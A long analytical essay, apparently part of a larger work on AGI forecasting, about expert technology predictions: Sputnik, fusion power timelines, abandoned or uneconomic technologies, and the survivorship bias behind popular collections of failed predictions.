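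President Eisenhower was not surprised. His staff secretary, Andrew Goodpaster, recalled him saying that he had been worrying about a Soviet satellite for three years or more. He had also accepted the risk of coming second. In 1955 his administration chose the Vanguard satellite project, which could not be ready before 1958, over an Army proposal to use an existing rocket and launch a year sooner. Eisenhower wanted the satellite to look peaceful and scientific, and not to expose or delay work on missiles. On 9 October 1957 he told reporters that Sputnik did not raise his apprehensions "one iota".

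Eisenhower badly misjudged how other people would react to the launch. He knew why the Soviet Union had got there first, so he saw it as a minor event. He also knew from secret U-2 spy plane flights that the Soviet Union was not far ahead in missiles, but he would not reveal this, so his calm looked like complacency. Senator Lyndon Johnson suggested that the superior American satellite might come with chrome trim and automatic windscreen wipers. Houghton thinks Eisenhower's grasp of the bigger picture may have blinded him to the public relations.

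The reaction was also foreseeable. Bissell had urged in 1954 that the United States go first for prestige, and Eisenhower's adviser Nelson Rockefeller called it in May 1955 "a race that we cannot afford to lose". The National Security Council included the point in the policy that Eisenhower approved that month, but he gave it little weight. Herbert Scoville, a senior CIA scientist, later blamed the agency for offering guesses when it needed facts, though Ryan and Keeley doubt that more facts would have changed Eisenhower's mind.

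American intelligence was much less sure about missiles than about satellites. In the March 1957 estimate, analysts reported no direct evidence that the Soviet Union was developing an intercontinental missile, but expected one to be ready for use by 1960 or 1961. When the Soviet Union announced a successful test that August, the CIA could neither confirm nor deny it. The shock of Sputnik then turned these cautious forecasts into inflated ones. Gainor records that Eisenhower received exaggerated figures for Soviet missiles until photographs from spy planes and the first American spy satellite corrected them around 1960.

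### Promises that did not come true

Rocket experts had been making unmet promises since the 1940s. In November 1945 an American government committee on guided missiles expected future missiles to carry atomic warheads and eventually to run on atomic fuel. Many experts shared the hope for atomic fuel, which Gainor noted in 2011 was still unrealized.

Sputnik raised expectations further. Two weeks after the launch, Science News published *Flight to Moon in 3 Years* (1957). The forecast was right with a year to spare if it meant a rocket without a crew, because Luna 2 hit the Moon in 1959, but almost nine years too early if it meant people.

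The best-known overpromises date from the summer of the Moon landing. In August 1969 Wernher von Braun, the engineer behind the Apollo programme's giant rocket, presented a committee under Vice President Spiro Agnew with a plan to send twelve astronauts to Mars, leaving in November 1981 and arriving the following year. The committee's report that September included schedules for a Moon base by the early 1980s and a first expedition to Mars in the same decade. President Nixon did not fund either. The last Apollo astronauts left the Moon in December 1972, nobody returned to its surface in the next fifty years, and nobody has been to Mars.

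Von Braun was describing what the United States could do if it paid for the work, much as the CIA had described what the Soviet Union could do in 1957. Only the Soviet government went ahead, so the CIA's statement looks like a good forecast and von Braun's looks foolish. Von Braun's schedule might also have slipped even with all the money he asked for, but nobody can check.

In an interview, *Interest in space science and space travel*, the physicist Freeman Dyson called the Moon missions a dead end because they were too expensive to keep up, which is the usual explanation for what happened after Apollo. Woolley had made nearly the same complaint at London Airport in 1956. Woolley was wrong that nobody would ever pay to go to the Moon, but a forecaster who applied his objection to Mars in 1969 would have been more accurate than von Braun.

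## Contrary case histories: fusion power and other technologies promised too soon

Fusion power is the usual counterexample to the stories about Rutherford, Wright and Fermi. In August 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, who ran India's atomic energy programme, predicted that fusion would supply useful electricity by 1975. *Nuclear fusion's moment of truth* (nuclear-news, 2026) reported that no fusion experiment had yet produced more electricity than its site consumed.

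Fusion, which powers the sun, releases energy by joining light nuclei into heavier ones, while fission releases it by splitting very heavy ones. Most projects plan to use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, as fuel. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, calculates that seawater holds enough deuterium to supply the world for 26 billion years at the present rate of consumption. That helps explain why people have kept working on fusion and promising it for seventy years.

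### What a fusion reactor must achieve

Nuclei repel each other because they are all positively charged, so they fuse only if they collide very fast, which requires extremely hot fuel. The fuel must also be dense enough for frequent collisions, and it must stay hot long enough for fusion to release at least as much energy as was used to heat it. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) explains how density, temperature and confinement time together determine a machine's energy gain. Physicists call this relation the Lawson criterion, after John Lawson, a British engineer who derived it in the same year as Bhabha's forecast.

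The triple product, a common measure of progress in fusion, is the fuel's density multiplied by its temperature and by how long it keeps its heat. Suppose a machine holds 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, about 250,000 times thinner than air, at 20 kiloelectronvolts (about 230 million degrees), and the fuel keeps its heat for half a second. The triple product is then 10²⁰ × 20 × 0.5, or 10²¹. In a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped machine that holds the fuel with magnetic fields, this is roughly enough for fusion to release as much energy as the heating supplies.

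A designer can accept a lower density in return for a longer confinement time, or the reverse. But Wurzel and Hsu (2025) warn in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* that temperature is not interchangeable with the other two. The American experiment MagLIF has passed 10²¹, but at only 2.6 kiloelectronvolts, which is much too cool to break even.

A machine that breaks even in this sense is still far from being a power plant. Physicists usually report gain as the fusion energy divided by the energy delivered to heat the fuel. A plant also has to turn heat into electricity, losing more than half of it, and run its own magnets, lasers and pumps. ITER, a giant tokamak that 35 nations are building in southern France, is meant to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, a gain of ten. According to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER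 vacuum vessel sector* (2026), it may need another 300 megawatts of electricity while it runs. ITER is an experiment and will have no turbines, but if it converted a third of its fusion power to electricity, it would produce about 170 megawatts and use at least 350.

### Bhabha and ZETA

Bhabha made his forecast in 1955, while presiding over the first United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, in Geneva. Gateway House quotes him as predicting that somebody would find a way to release fusion energy in a controlled manner "within the next two decades". He granted that the technical problems were formidable, but he reminded the delegates that Fermi's reactor had first run less than fifteen years earlier. People were already using the history of atomic energy as a reason for optimism, and in this case their optimism was misplaced.

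Scientific American called the forecast one of the major surprises of the conference. Time reported that some scientists found it highly optimistic, though Bhabha insisted he was being conservative. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said that fusion was a long-range project and that uranium would remain the standard fuel for some time, barring an unforeseen breakthrough. Strauss was right, but people who tell the story of fusion quote Bhabha's forecast instead, and they quote Strauss for saying a year earlier that electricity would one day be "too cheap to meter".

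For a few months, a British experiment seemed to prove Bhabha right. ZETA, a ring-shaped machine at the Harwell laboratory, sent a large current through deuterium gas, and the current's magnetic field squeezed the gas away from the walls. In 1957 the machine began to give off neutrons, which deuterium nuclei can release when they fuse. Harwell announced the result in January 1958. Its director, John Cockcroft, who had split lithium nuclei in Rutherford's laboratory in 1932, told reporters he was 90 per cent certain that the neutrons came from fusion in the hot gas. The press was ready to believe him. In Austin's account, the promise of almost limitless fusion power had transfixed some people since Bhabha's speech, despite the euphoria over Britain's new fission reactors.

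The neutrons were real, but the heat of the gas had not produced them. In a gas hot enough to fuse, nuclei move in all directions, so the neutrons have the same average energy whichever way they leave. Harwell's physicists found that neutrons leaving along the current had a different energy from those leaving against it. Instabilities in the gas had accelerated a small number of nuclei, which then hit slow ones. This process, like the reactions Rutherford had dismissed, uses far more energy than it releases. Harwell withdrew its claim in May.

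A single miss at 90 per cent certainty is as weak a guide to Cockcroft's judgement as the ten per cent estimate is to Fermi's. Like the disbelief in the Wrights, it was a mistake about what had already happened, but the newspapers of 1958 celebrated a success that had not occurred, whereas those of 1906 had ignored real flights.

ITER's *Two weeks in September, 1958* describes how the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union revealed their secret fusion research at a second Geneva conference that September. All three had been struggling to keep hot gas from escaping their magnetic traps. When reporters asked Bhabha how long fusion would take now, he answered, "Twenty minus two," according to Modern Power Systems. He was keeping to his original date, which turned out to be wrong.

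### Official dates

Governments later set their own dates. *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?* (Takeda, Keeley and Managi, 2023) collects statements from 45 publications, including several official plans, about when fusion would arrive. The entries below from 1989 onwards come from that collection.

| Year | Who | Forecast or target | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Homi Bhabha | Electricity from fusion by 1975 | Missed |
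| 1976 | US energy research agency | A demonstration plant in 1998, with enough funding | No plant, and much less funding |
| 1980 | US Congress | A demonstration plant around 2000 | Missed |
| 1989 | US committee under John Holdren | Large-scale commercial use in 2015 at the earliest, probably 2030 or later | Right so far |
| 2005 | Target reported by Stephen Dean, a fusion researcher | A demonstration plant running in 2025 | Missed |
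| 2012 | European fusion roadmap | Electricity from fusion by 2050 | Open |
| 2016 | H. Hornfeld, in a fusion journal | Commercial electricity probably ten years away | No commercial plant |

Holdren's committee was made up of specialists, and they were among the pessimists about fusion who proved correct. A history of fusion that describes only overpromising has to omit them.

ITER's dates have slipped repeatedly. When construction began in 2010, the project expected its first plasma (hot, electrically charged gas) in 2018. In 2016 its council moved the date to 2025. The current plan is to start fusion with deuterium alone in 2035, so the wait is now nine years, one year longer than it was in 2010. This comparison is slightly unfair, because the old plans began with a brief plasma test, while the new plan starts with a more complete machine.

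### How many years away

Takeda and his co-authors tested the old joke that fusion is thirty years away and always will be. They took the number of years until fusion given in each publication in their sample, which covers 1985 to 2022, and used the midpoint when a publication gave a range. They fitted straight lines and curves separately to forecasts of a demonstration plant and forecasts of a commercial one.

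Their curve for demonstration plants gives the following waits. Adding each wait to its year gives the date that forecasters were expecting.

| Approximate year of forecast | Years away | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 19.3 | 2012 |
| 2003 | 28.3 | 2031 |
| 2013 | 27.8 | 2041 |
| 2023 | 17.8 | 2041 |

The expected date moved back by almost thirty years in two decades and then stopped moving. Over the next ten years the wait shrank by ten years, as it should if the forecast is good, but nobody will know whether it is until about 2041.

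The data are weak, however. Takeda and colleagues counted repetitions of the joke as forecasts, arguing that a writer who quotes it probably shares the sentiment. They counted a remark that fusion "has been 50 years away since I was a boy" as a forecast of fifty years, and did the same with the description of a 2011 book written to dispel the notion that fusion is always fifty years away. The search was not systematic, and the straight-line trends were not statistically significant (p = 0.21 for demonstration plants and 0.17 for commercial ones). The curves fitted better, but the drop at the end partly reflects private companies' promises. Takeda, whom Gizmodo lists as chief strategist of a fusion start-up, repeated the figures there as a sign of progress.

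Peter Turchi, a physicist with sixty years in the field, instead recalls in *Fusion power's future* (2022) that when the research programmes were ten years old the reactor was ten years away, when they were twenty years old it was twenty years away, and so on. Lengthening the forecast in this way may be a reasonable way to learn from failure. Yudkowsky's die-roller knows that the die has six sides, but if nobody knows how many sides it has, every failed throw suggests that there are more of them, and the expected wait should grow. The figures from the 1990s and 2000s fit Turchi's memory better than the recent ones do.

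### Money and measured progress

One of fusion researchers' two main answers to the joke is that governments never paid for the early plans. The American plan of 1976 set out five levels of spending, with a demonstration plant arriving sooner at the higher levels. Its planners thought the lowest level might never lead to a practical reactor. American spending rose for a few years, fell during the 1980s, and ended up below even that level. The 1998 date was therefore a conditional forecast, like von Braun's schedule for Mars, and the government did not provide the funding it required.

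This is a good defence of the 1976 plan but not of fusion forecasts in general. Bhabha attached no such condition. Some projects that got their funding were also late, including ITER and the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a huge American laser that was supposed to reach its main goal by 2012 but took until 2022. More money would probably have brought fusion closer, but nobody can say by how much. Predicting when a technology will arrive also requires predicting its funding, and fusion's planners predicted funding no better than they predicted the physics.

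The other answer is that fusion has improved enormously. Melanie Windridge of the Fusion Industry Association told the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, that the joke is "a bit sad because, in reality, progress is being made". Between the late 1960s and the late 1990s, the best tokamaks raised the triple product about ten-thousandfold. In 1997 JET, a European tokamak in England, produced fusion power equal to about two-thirds of the heating power it received.

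Magnetic fusion then stalled on both measures. As of 2025, the tokamak record for the triple product still dated from 1996, and no magnetic device had beaten JET's 1997 gain. JET set records for total energy with 59 megajoules in 2021 and 69 megajoules in 2023, but with gains of only 0.33 and 0.37. Wurzel and Hsu point out that its operators were practising long pulses for ITER rather than trying for a record gain.

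Somebody who extended the triple product's trend in 1997 would have expected a machine of ITER's performance within about ten years. Such a machine was physically possible, but it had to be so large that dozens of countries needed to share the cost, and agreeing on it and building it have taken decades. The triple product also leaves out much of what a power plant needs, such as walls that survive years of neutron damage and a price that utilities will pay. A real and steep trend can therefore be a poor guide to when a product will go on sale.

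### Fusion in late 2026

NIF reached its goal on 5 December 2022, when its lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to a capsule of fuel that released about 3.1, a gain of 1.5. No controlled fusion experiment had passed a gain of one before. At an event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026), Kim Budil, the director of the laboratory that runs NIF, said that the physicist who proposed the method sixty years earlier expected it to take about 1,000 joules of laser energy; it took two million. The lasers also drew roughly 300 megajoules from the grid for that shot, so the experiment was far from producing net electricity.

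The record yield has since risen to 8.6 megajoules from 2.08 megajoules of laser light, a gain of 4.13, achieved on 7 April 2025 (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2026). By the following year, damage to the optics had become a problem, and *National Ignition Facility Update* (Brunton, 2026) reported a temporary limit on the laser's energy while staff worked on a recovery.

ITER is also making progress under its revised schedule. According to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026), its builders lowered the seventh of the reactor's nine sections into place on 25 and 26 November and expect to install the last two by mid-2027. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reported in July that the sixth had gone in almost six months early.

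Private companies now make the boldest promises about fusion. Gibney (2026), in *Nuclear-fusion firm says plant will deliver electricity to grid*, reports almost $10 billion of investment in them over the past decade and names three that promise commercial plants by the early 2030s. One of them, Commonwealth Fusion Systems, is building a compact tokamak called SPARC in Massachusetts. In 2021 the company expected SPARC to show a gain above one in 2025. Its chief executive estimated that the machine was about 80 per cent complete in August 2026 (Trabish 2026, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*). On the company's blog that month, Shankland (2026), in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, still expected SPARC to be the second machine in the world to show that gain, after NIF.

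Helion, a company near Seattle, went further and promised net electricity from a prototype as soon as 2024. Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, found that the company now speaks only of "demonstrating electricity from fusion". That requires turning some fusion energy into electricity, but not generating more electricity than the machine uses. Helion had also said that its first power plant would supply electricity in 2028. It now says on its website that the plant will "begin initial operations" that year, without defining the phrase, and Heatmap News' *What the CEO of America's Second-Richest Fusion Company Wants* (2026) gives the end of 2030 as the new date for full power. If Helion connects the plant in 2028 and reaches full power later, its supporters and critics will disagree about whether it kept its original promise.

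Two physicists published papers in 2026 questioning whether Helion's method can work. Timothée Nicolas told Neuhauser that the company's assumptions seemed "wrong by orders of magnitude", though he described himself as on the pessimistic side. Helion replies that it recovers energy before the fuel cools, and more efficiently than older estimates allow. Neuhauser notes that Helion's bold claims helped it raise $1.5 billion. Investors reward founders for promising early dates long before anyone can check them, whereas Rutherford received no such reward for his pessimism.

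Specialists still disagree about when commercial fusion power will arrive. In the Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024, updated January 2026), someone who has long studied fusion rejects publicity suggesting it will come within ten to twenty years.

### Never, late and uneconomic

A technology may never work, may work later than promised, or may work on time but cost too much for wide use. These outcomes count against different forecasts. Fusion power is late so far, and it may still never work or turn out too expensive to use widely.

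The nuclear-powered aeroplane comes closest to a technology that never arrived, although its development was abandoned rather than proved impossible. In 1948 a panel at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology advised the American government that building one would take about fifteen years and cost more than a billion dollars. The government wanted a bomber that could stay in the air for days. Engineers ran jet engines on heat from a reactor in ground tests in Idaho, and a converted bomber carried a working reactor into the air, although ordinary engines powered the flights. But shielding the crew from radiation made any practical design extremely heavy, and a crash could have contaminated the ground around it. Meanwhile, long-range missiles removed most of the need for such a bomber. President Kennedy cancelled the programme in March 1961, after nearly fifteen years and about a billion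 dollars, and told Congress that a militarily useful aircraft was still "very remote".

Supersonic passenger travel proved technically feasible but unprofitable, and forecasters badly overestimated demand for it. In the 1960s, American officials expected airlines to want about 500 supersonic airliners by 1990. Boeing designed its 747 so that airlines could easily convert it to carry freight once passengers had moved to faster aircraft. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from January 1976 to October 2003, but its makers built only 20, of which 14 entered airline service. It burned far more fuel per passenger than a 747, a greater disadvantage after oil prices rose sharply in 1973, and its sonic boom kept it from flying at full speed over most land.

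Flying cars also exist. In 1940 Henry Ford told people to expect "a combination airplane and motorcar", and in 1956 American regulators approved the Aerocar, a small car with detachable wings. Its inventor, Moulton Taylor, built only a handful. A vehicle light enough to fly well makes a flimsy car, and the owner needed a pilot's licence and a runway. Ford named no year, so his remark, like most early promises about radium, does not count as a missed date.

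Driverless cars arrived later than their developers predicted. In September 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless service to the public in October 2020, about three years after Brin's deadline and only in Phoenix. Elon Musk's prediction was further off. In April 2019 he said that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the next year, but the company didn't start a service until June 2025, and that was a small one in Austin with an employee in each car. Ordinary traffic turned out to be easier to handle than roadworks, emergency vehicles and other rare situations, which took engineers years to deal with.

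Driverless cars had also, at first, progressed faster than expected. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of a task that is very hard to program. Six years later Google revealed that its cars had driven 140,000 miles, with people aboard to take over when necessary. A writer can start the story in 2004 to show that experts underestimate technology, or in 2012 to show that they overestimate it.

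Any one of these cases refutes the claim that experts are always too pessimistic about technology. But the technologies fell short of expectations for such different reasons that no single lesson applies to AGI. A sceptic who compares AGI with Concorde predicts that it will work but cost too much, while one who compares it with fusion predicts a long delay before it works at all.

These cases don't show how often technologies are overpromised either, because critics pick them just as other writers pick Fermi and Wright. The Time article that reported Bhabha's forecast contains two others that hardly anyone repeats. British scientists said their country planned to get 40 per cent of its electricity from nuclear reactors by 1975, but the actual share was about a tenth. The first large American nuclear power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, was due to start supplying Pittsburgh in 1957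 and did so that December.

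## How collections of failed predictions are put together

Readers usually encounter Rutherford, Newcomb and Woolley in lists of bad predictions. A remark must meet other requirements besides being wrong to make such a list, and each one excludes forecasts that readers would need to judge how well experts predict in general. Woolley's "utter bilge" remark of January 1956 is a convenient example because it met every requirement.

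### From forecast to anecdote

Most experts never comment publicly on most technologies, and one who thinks an idea too silly to discuss leaves nothing to quote. Woolley's opinion is on record because reporters happened to ask him and wrote down his answer. Nobody is known to have written down Wilbur Wright's forecast when he made it in 1901. It survives because he became famous and told the story himself.

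A dismissal of spaceflight gets into these collections because people later went to the Moon. Selecting by outcome in this way probably removes more predictions than any other step, because it removes every dismissal that was right. The US Army's Board of Ordnance and Fortification, which turned the Wrights away in 1905, presumably turned away inventors of perpetual motion machines too. Historians quote its letters to the Wrights, but hardly anyone has a reason to look for any letters rejecting machines that nobody remembers. The promises made for those machines are also forgotten, so the collections omit both the inventors who were wrong and the experts who were right. This makes inventors look better than they were and experts look worse.

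Collections of failed predictions also leave out forecasts that nobody can check yet. In the newspaper column *Navasky's Satire*, Nader recalled the economist John Kenneth Galbraith begging the futurist Herman Kahn, who liked to predict many decades ahead, to come back into this century "so we can judge you".

Woolley's title of Astronomer Royal made his remark worth repeating. The preference for famous speakers excludes both good and bad forecasts. But it may well lower the quality of those that remain, because reporters ask famous people about subjects outside their field, as they did with Woolley. The usual lists omit H. H. Sheldon, who correctly disagreed with Rutherford in 1933.

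Woolley's phrase "utter bilge" is easy to quote because it is only two words long. Collections of failed predictions leave out his argument about cost, which was longer and much better. A careful forecast is unlikely to become an anecdote even when it is correct. For example, the 1989 fusion forecast by Holdren's committee has held up well so far, but it isn't entertaining to quote.

Finally, somebody had a use for the quotation, as supporters of space travel did for Woolley's and critics of fusion do for Bhabha's. Later writers can then copy from earlier ones without searching themselves, which is probably how Ord, Yudkowsky and Russell came to share the same four cases.

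### Clarke's two kinds of failure

Arthur C. Clarke had twice chaired the British Interplanetary Society, which promoted space travel, so he had heard such dismissals himself. According to the Clarke Foundation's *Arthur C Clarke*, his book *Profiles of the Future* (1962) grew out of essays he began in 1958, a few months after Sputnik had embarrassed sceptics of space travel. The book opens with two chapters on the hazards of prophecy. Clarke describes no systematic search for examples. He picked cases that illustrated his point and said competent people had made such mistakes with "monotonous regularity".

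Clarke divided the mistakes into two kinds. In a failure of nerve, the expert has all the relevant facts but refuses to accept what they imply. In a failure of imagination, the expert reasons correctly from the known facts but does not allow for the vital ones that are still undiscovered. Clarke's examples of the second kind include Rutherford on atomic energy and the French philosopher Auguste Comte, who declared in 1835 that nobody could ever learn what the stars are made of. About 25 years later, chemists and physicists began to find out by splitting starlight into its colours.

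Clarke's distinction between failures of nerve and failures of imagination is useful but hard to apply fairly. In the chapter reprinted in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017), Clarke says that all the basic facts of aeronautics were available, in the writings of Cayley, Chanute and others, when Newcomb "proved" flight impossible. Yet the published figures for lift were unreliable, and the Wrights had not published their own better ones, so Newcomb could not have looked up the design of an aeroplane. His mistake looks more like a failure of nerve to someone who knows how soon the Wrights flew.

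Clarke used the terms loosely. In a later talk he told the story of a chief engineer of the British Post Office who saw no need for the telephone because Britain had plenty of messenger boys. Clarke called this a failure of imagination, though the engineer's mistake didn't come from a missing scientific discovery. The telephone already existed, and he misjudged what people would want.

Clarke also drew a general rule from his cases, now known as Clarke's first law. According to the law, a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when he says that something is possible, and "very probably wrong" when he says that it is impossible. Clarke's examples cannot show how often such scientists are wrong, because he chose them for being wrong. Scientists have also correctly called perpetual motion impossible for centuries. Isaac Asimov later proposed an exception to the law: when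 the public takes up an idea with fervour and the elderly scientists denounce it, the scientists are probably right.

Elsewhere in the book, Clarke listed things that people had imagined long before anyone could make them, including flying machines, robots, invisibility and immortality. He said that some had arrived, some would arrive and some might be impossible, and he did not claim to know which. Because the list includes technologies that never came, it is a better starting point for a base rate than his quotations.

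### *The Experts Speak*

Christopher Cerf and Victor Navasky published a much larger collection, *The Experts Speak*, in 1984. Navasky edited the *Nation* and had earlier run a satirical magazine. While preparing the book, they set up an "Institute of Expertology", which asked the public to send examples of failed expertise, but not of experts who had been right, to an address in New York. Nader's column passed on the request.

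*The Experts Speak: The Definitive Compendium of Authoritative Misinformation*, by Cerf and Navasky, has "a couple of thousand" examples in its expanded edition, according to its publisher, Penguin Random House. The publisher also says that the experts have been wrong about everything under the sun and beyond it. Somebody has been wrong in every field, but the number of mistakes doesn't show how often experts are wrong. Two thousand mistakes would be a terrible record out of three thousand forecasts and a superb one out of a million. Cerf and Navasky were at least partly joking, so it would be unfair to fault their book as a statistical study, but it is a problem when readers cite it as one.

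The column includes four of the project's quotations as samples, and two are mislabeled. A professor's prediction that electric light would vanish after the Paris Exhibition is dated 1978, a century too late. The column also says Franklin Roosevelt doubted in 1922, as assistant secretary of the navy, that aircraft could sink a fleet, but he had left that job in 1920. Nader adds that scientists in the 1950s promised atomic energy "too cheap to meter", but the phrase came from Strauss, a financier by profession.

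In the same column, Nader advises readers to ask how accurate the experts on both sides of a controversy have been in the past. This is the right question, but readers can't answer it from a collection of failures, because it leaves out the predictions that were correct.

### The patent commissioner and the five computers

In *The Experts Speak*, Cerf and Navasky quote Charles Duell, head of the US Patent Office, as saying in 1899 that "everything that can be invented has been invented". Samuel Sass, a retired General Electric librarian, investigated the remark after it appeared in magazine advertisements. In *A Patently False Patent Myth* (1989), Sass explains that Cerf and Navasky printed it as though it came from Duell's annual report, but their source note cited a 1981 book, *Facts and Fallacies* by Chris Morgan and David Langford, who gave no source. In his actual report for 1899, Duell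 asked Congress to help improve the patent system and showed patents rising from 435 in 1837 to 25,527. Sass wrote to Navasky to ask where Duell had made the remark and got no reply.

Other researchers have since traced earlier pieces of the legend. They include the quotation researcher Garson O'Toole (*Anecdote Origin*, 2023), the Yale librarian Fred Shapiro (*You can quote them*) and the etymologist Barry Popik (*Everything that can be invented has been invented*).

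| Year | What appeared in print | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| 1843 | Henry Ellsworth, then patent commissioner, writes that progress seems to foreshadow a time "when human improvement must end" | Sass |
| 1883 | An unnamed examiner is said to have resigned forty years earlier, thinking invention finished, and taken up portrait painting | O'Toole |
| 1899 | A boy in a *Punch* joke says that nobody needs to examine patents, because everything has been invented | Shapiro |
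| 1976 | Books and newspapers begin to name Duell | Popik |
| 1981 | Morgan and Langford have the office's head, whom they do not name, urge the president to abolish it | Sass |
| 1984 | Cerf and Navasky place the words in Duell's report | Sass |

Ellsworth did write his sentence, but as a flourish about how fast inventions were coming. Conversable Economist's *Exonerating Henry Ellsworth and Charles Duell, Former U.S. Commissioners of Patents* (2015) quotes a 1940 investigation that found he expected many further improvements, especially in farming. Popik quotes Duell predicting in 1902, boldly and accurately, that the new century's inventions would make all earlier ones look insignificant, yet the legend has made him the standard example of someone who could not imagine progress.

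Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, is often said to have predicted in 1943 that there was a world market for perhaps five computers, but no one has found the remark in his speeches or papers. IBM traces it to his son, Thomas Watson Jr., who told stockholders in April 1953 about the IBM 701, an expensive scientific machine. The company had shown the plans to about twenty likely customers, expecting five orders, and received eighteen. IBM did underestimate demand, but only for this one model, and Watson Jr. told the story because the result was better than he had expected.

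Some experts did say something close to the quotation falsely attributed to Watson. Charles Galton Darwin, who ran Britain's National Physical Laboratory, thought in 1946 that one machine might be enough for the whole country. A colleague remembered the Cambridge mathematician Douglas Hartree saying around 1951 that the three computers then being built in Britain would do all the calculations the country would ever need. These remarks are better evidence of expert error than anything attributed to Watson, yet few people repeat them, perhaps because few have heard of either man. The computer designer Gordon Bell has pointed out that a 1943 forecast of five computers would have stayed true for about ten years.

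Cerf and Navasky took the Watson quotation from Morgan and Langford too, so a reader who found either remark in both books might have wrongly thought that it had been confirmed independently. Cerf and Navasky printed their sources, which is how Sass could trace the remarks.

Mistakes like these are common among the most popular quotations. *A fine job of debunking bogus quotes* (Bott, 2005) reports that the journalist Kevin Maney, a biographer of Watson, checked about half a dozen of the technology industry's favourites and found only one to be genuine. Shapiro goes further and says that spectacularly wrong predictions are usually apocryphal, because people like to feel cleverer than the authorities. But both men were looking at the most famous lines, and a line can become famous more easily if it does not have to match what the speaker said. Their findings do not show that most of the two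 thousand entries in *The Experts Speak* are false. Newcomb's article, Woolley's "utter bilge" and Bush's testimony are all real, though the short versions leave out a good deal.

### The aircraft that did not return

What is lost between a forecast and its retelling creates survivorship bias, the error of looking only at what lasted. People usually explain this bias with a story about Abraham Wald, a mathematician in the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University during the Second World War. The military wanted to armour bombers where the returning ones had the most holes. Wald told them to armour the places with the fewest, because bombers hit there had not come back.

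The core of the Wald story is well supported, but there is almost no evidence for its dramatic details. Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, at first found only some very technical memoranda and two vague mentions in a memoir, and called most of the rest a plausible reconstruction. He added a postscript after another statistician sent him a note by W. Allen Wallis, who had directed research in Wald's group. Wallis confirmed that the military was inclined to protect the parts that showed the most hits, and that Wald worked out how to correct for the missing aircraft. Nobody has found a record of a meeting in which Wald overruled the generals. Liu (2025), in *That Survivorship Bias Plane*, traced the well-known picture of an aeroplane covered in red dots to a web designer, Cameron Moll, who put made-up dots on the outline of a transport aircraft around 2005.

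The memoranda, which the Center for Naval Analyses published as Wald (1980), in *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, show how the correction works. In one example with invented data, 400 aircraft set out and 359 return. Of those, 240 have no hits, 68 have one, 29 have two, 12 have three and 10 have four. Let q be the chance that an aircraft survives any one hit. An aircraft that takes two hits then gets home with probability q², so dividing the share of aircraft that returned with two holes by q² gives the share that took two hits in the first place. Wald assumed that every aircraft without a hit returned, so the other 40 per cent must all have taken at least one:

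0.170/q + 0.072/q² + 0.030/q³ + 0.025/q⁴ = 0.400

The solution is about 0.85, so one hit brings down an aircraft about 15 per cent of the time.

Wald then compared hits on different parts of the aircraft. The engines make up 27 per cent of the aircraft's area, so they would have about 54 of the 202 holes on the returning aircraft if hits there were no deadlier than hits elsewhere. They have only 39, or 19 per cent. Multiplying 0.85, the overall chance of surviving a hit, by the ratio of 19 to 27 gives a 61 per cent chance of surviving a hit on an engine. The fuselage has twice as many holes as the engines, but a hit there brings the aircraft down only 5 per cent of the time. In a later example, Wald noted that such results could help decide where to put armour.

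Collections of failed predictions leave out correct dismissals of machines that nobody built, just as Wald's data left out the aircraft that did not return. Wald could correct for the missing aircraft because he knew how many had set out and assumed that hits fell evenly over their surface. Nobody knows how many technologies experts dismissed in 1903 or 1933, and there is no equally natural assumption about which ones they were likely to dismiss. Nobody can therefore calculate from the anecdotes alone how often experts are wrong.

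### Choosing cases by their outcome

Survivorship bias can arise unintentionally, because records disappear. A researcher can cause much the same problem by deliberately studying only cases that ended in a certain way. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, warned fellow political scientists about this habit, which they call selection on the dependent variable. The dependent variable is the outcome a researcher is trying to explain.

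In one of Geddes's examples, scholars had looked at fast-growing countries such as South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore, seen that their governments repressed trade unions, and concluded that repression helped growth. Geddes added other developing countries, regardless of how fast they had grown. Many slow-growing ones had also repressed unions, and the supposed connection largely disappeared. She also tested a well-known theory of revolutions on Latin American countries, most of which had not had a revolution. In all, she retested the arguments of three admired studies on cases chosen without regard to the outcome, and each time she reached a different conclusion from the original.

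A history of technology that starts from aeroplanes, reactors and satellites has the same design as the studies of fast-growing countries. Its writer chooses technologies that arrived, finds an eminent person who dismissed each one, and infers that dismissals mean little. Testing that inference requires looking for dismissals of technologies that did not arrive. In 1961 Kennedy called a useful nuclear aircraft remote, much as Bohr had called atomic energy remote in 1936. Bohr was wrong within seven years and Kennedy has been right for 65, so a collector of surprises would use only Bohr's remark.

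Collections of overpromises have the same fault in reverse. A critic who starts from fusion, flying cars and Concorde will find plenty of enthusiasts, but could find just as many by starting from electric light, which succeeded. Combining the two kinds of collection does not give a fair sample either, because the share of each kind of prediction would depend on how hard the compilers had searched.

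### The case for collecting failures

These objections do not apply to the oldest use of such stories, which is to refute a universal claim. Someone who says that a technology cannot arrive soon because a leading expert has called it impossible is relying on a rule, and a single true exception, such as Newcomb's, disproves that rule. It does not matter how Clarke came across Newcomb or how many other astronomers were right. One checked quotation is therefore more useful here than two thousand unchecked ones, and the quotation attributed to Duell is of no use because there is no good evidence that he said it.

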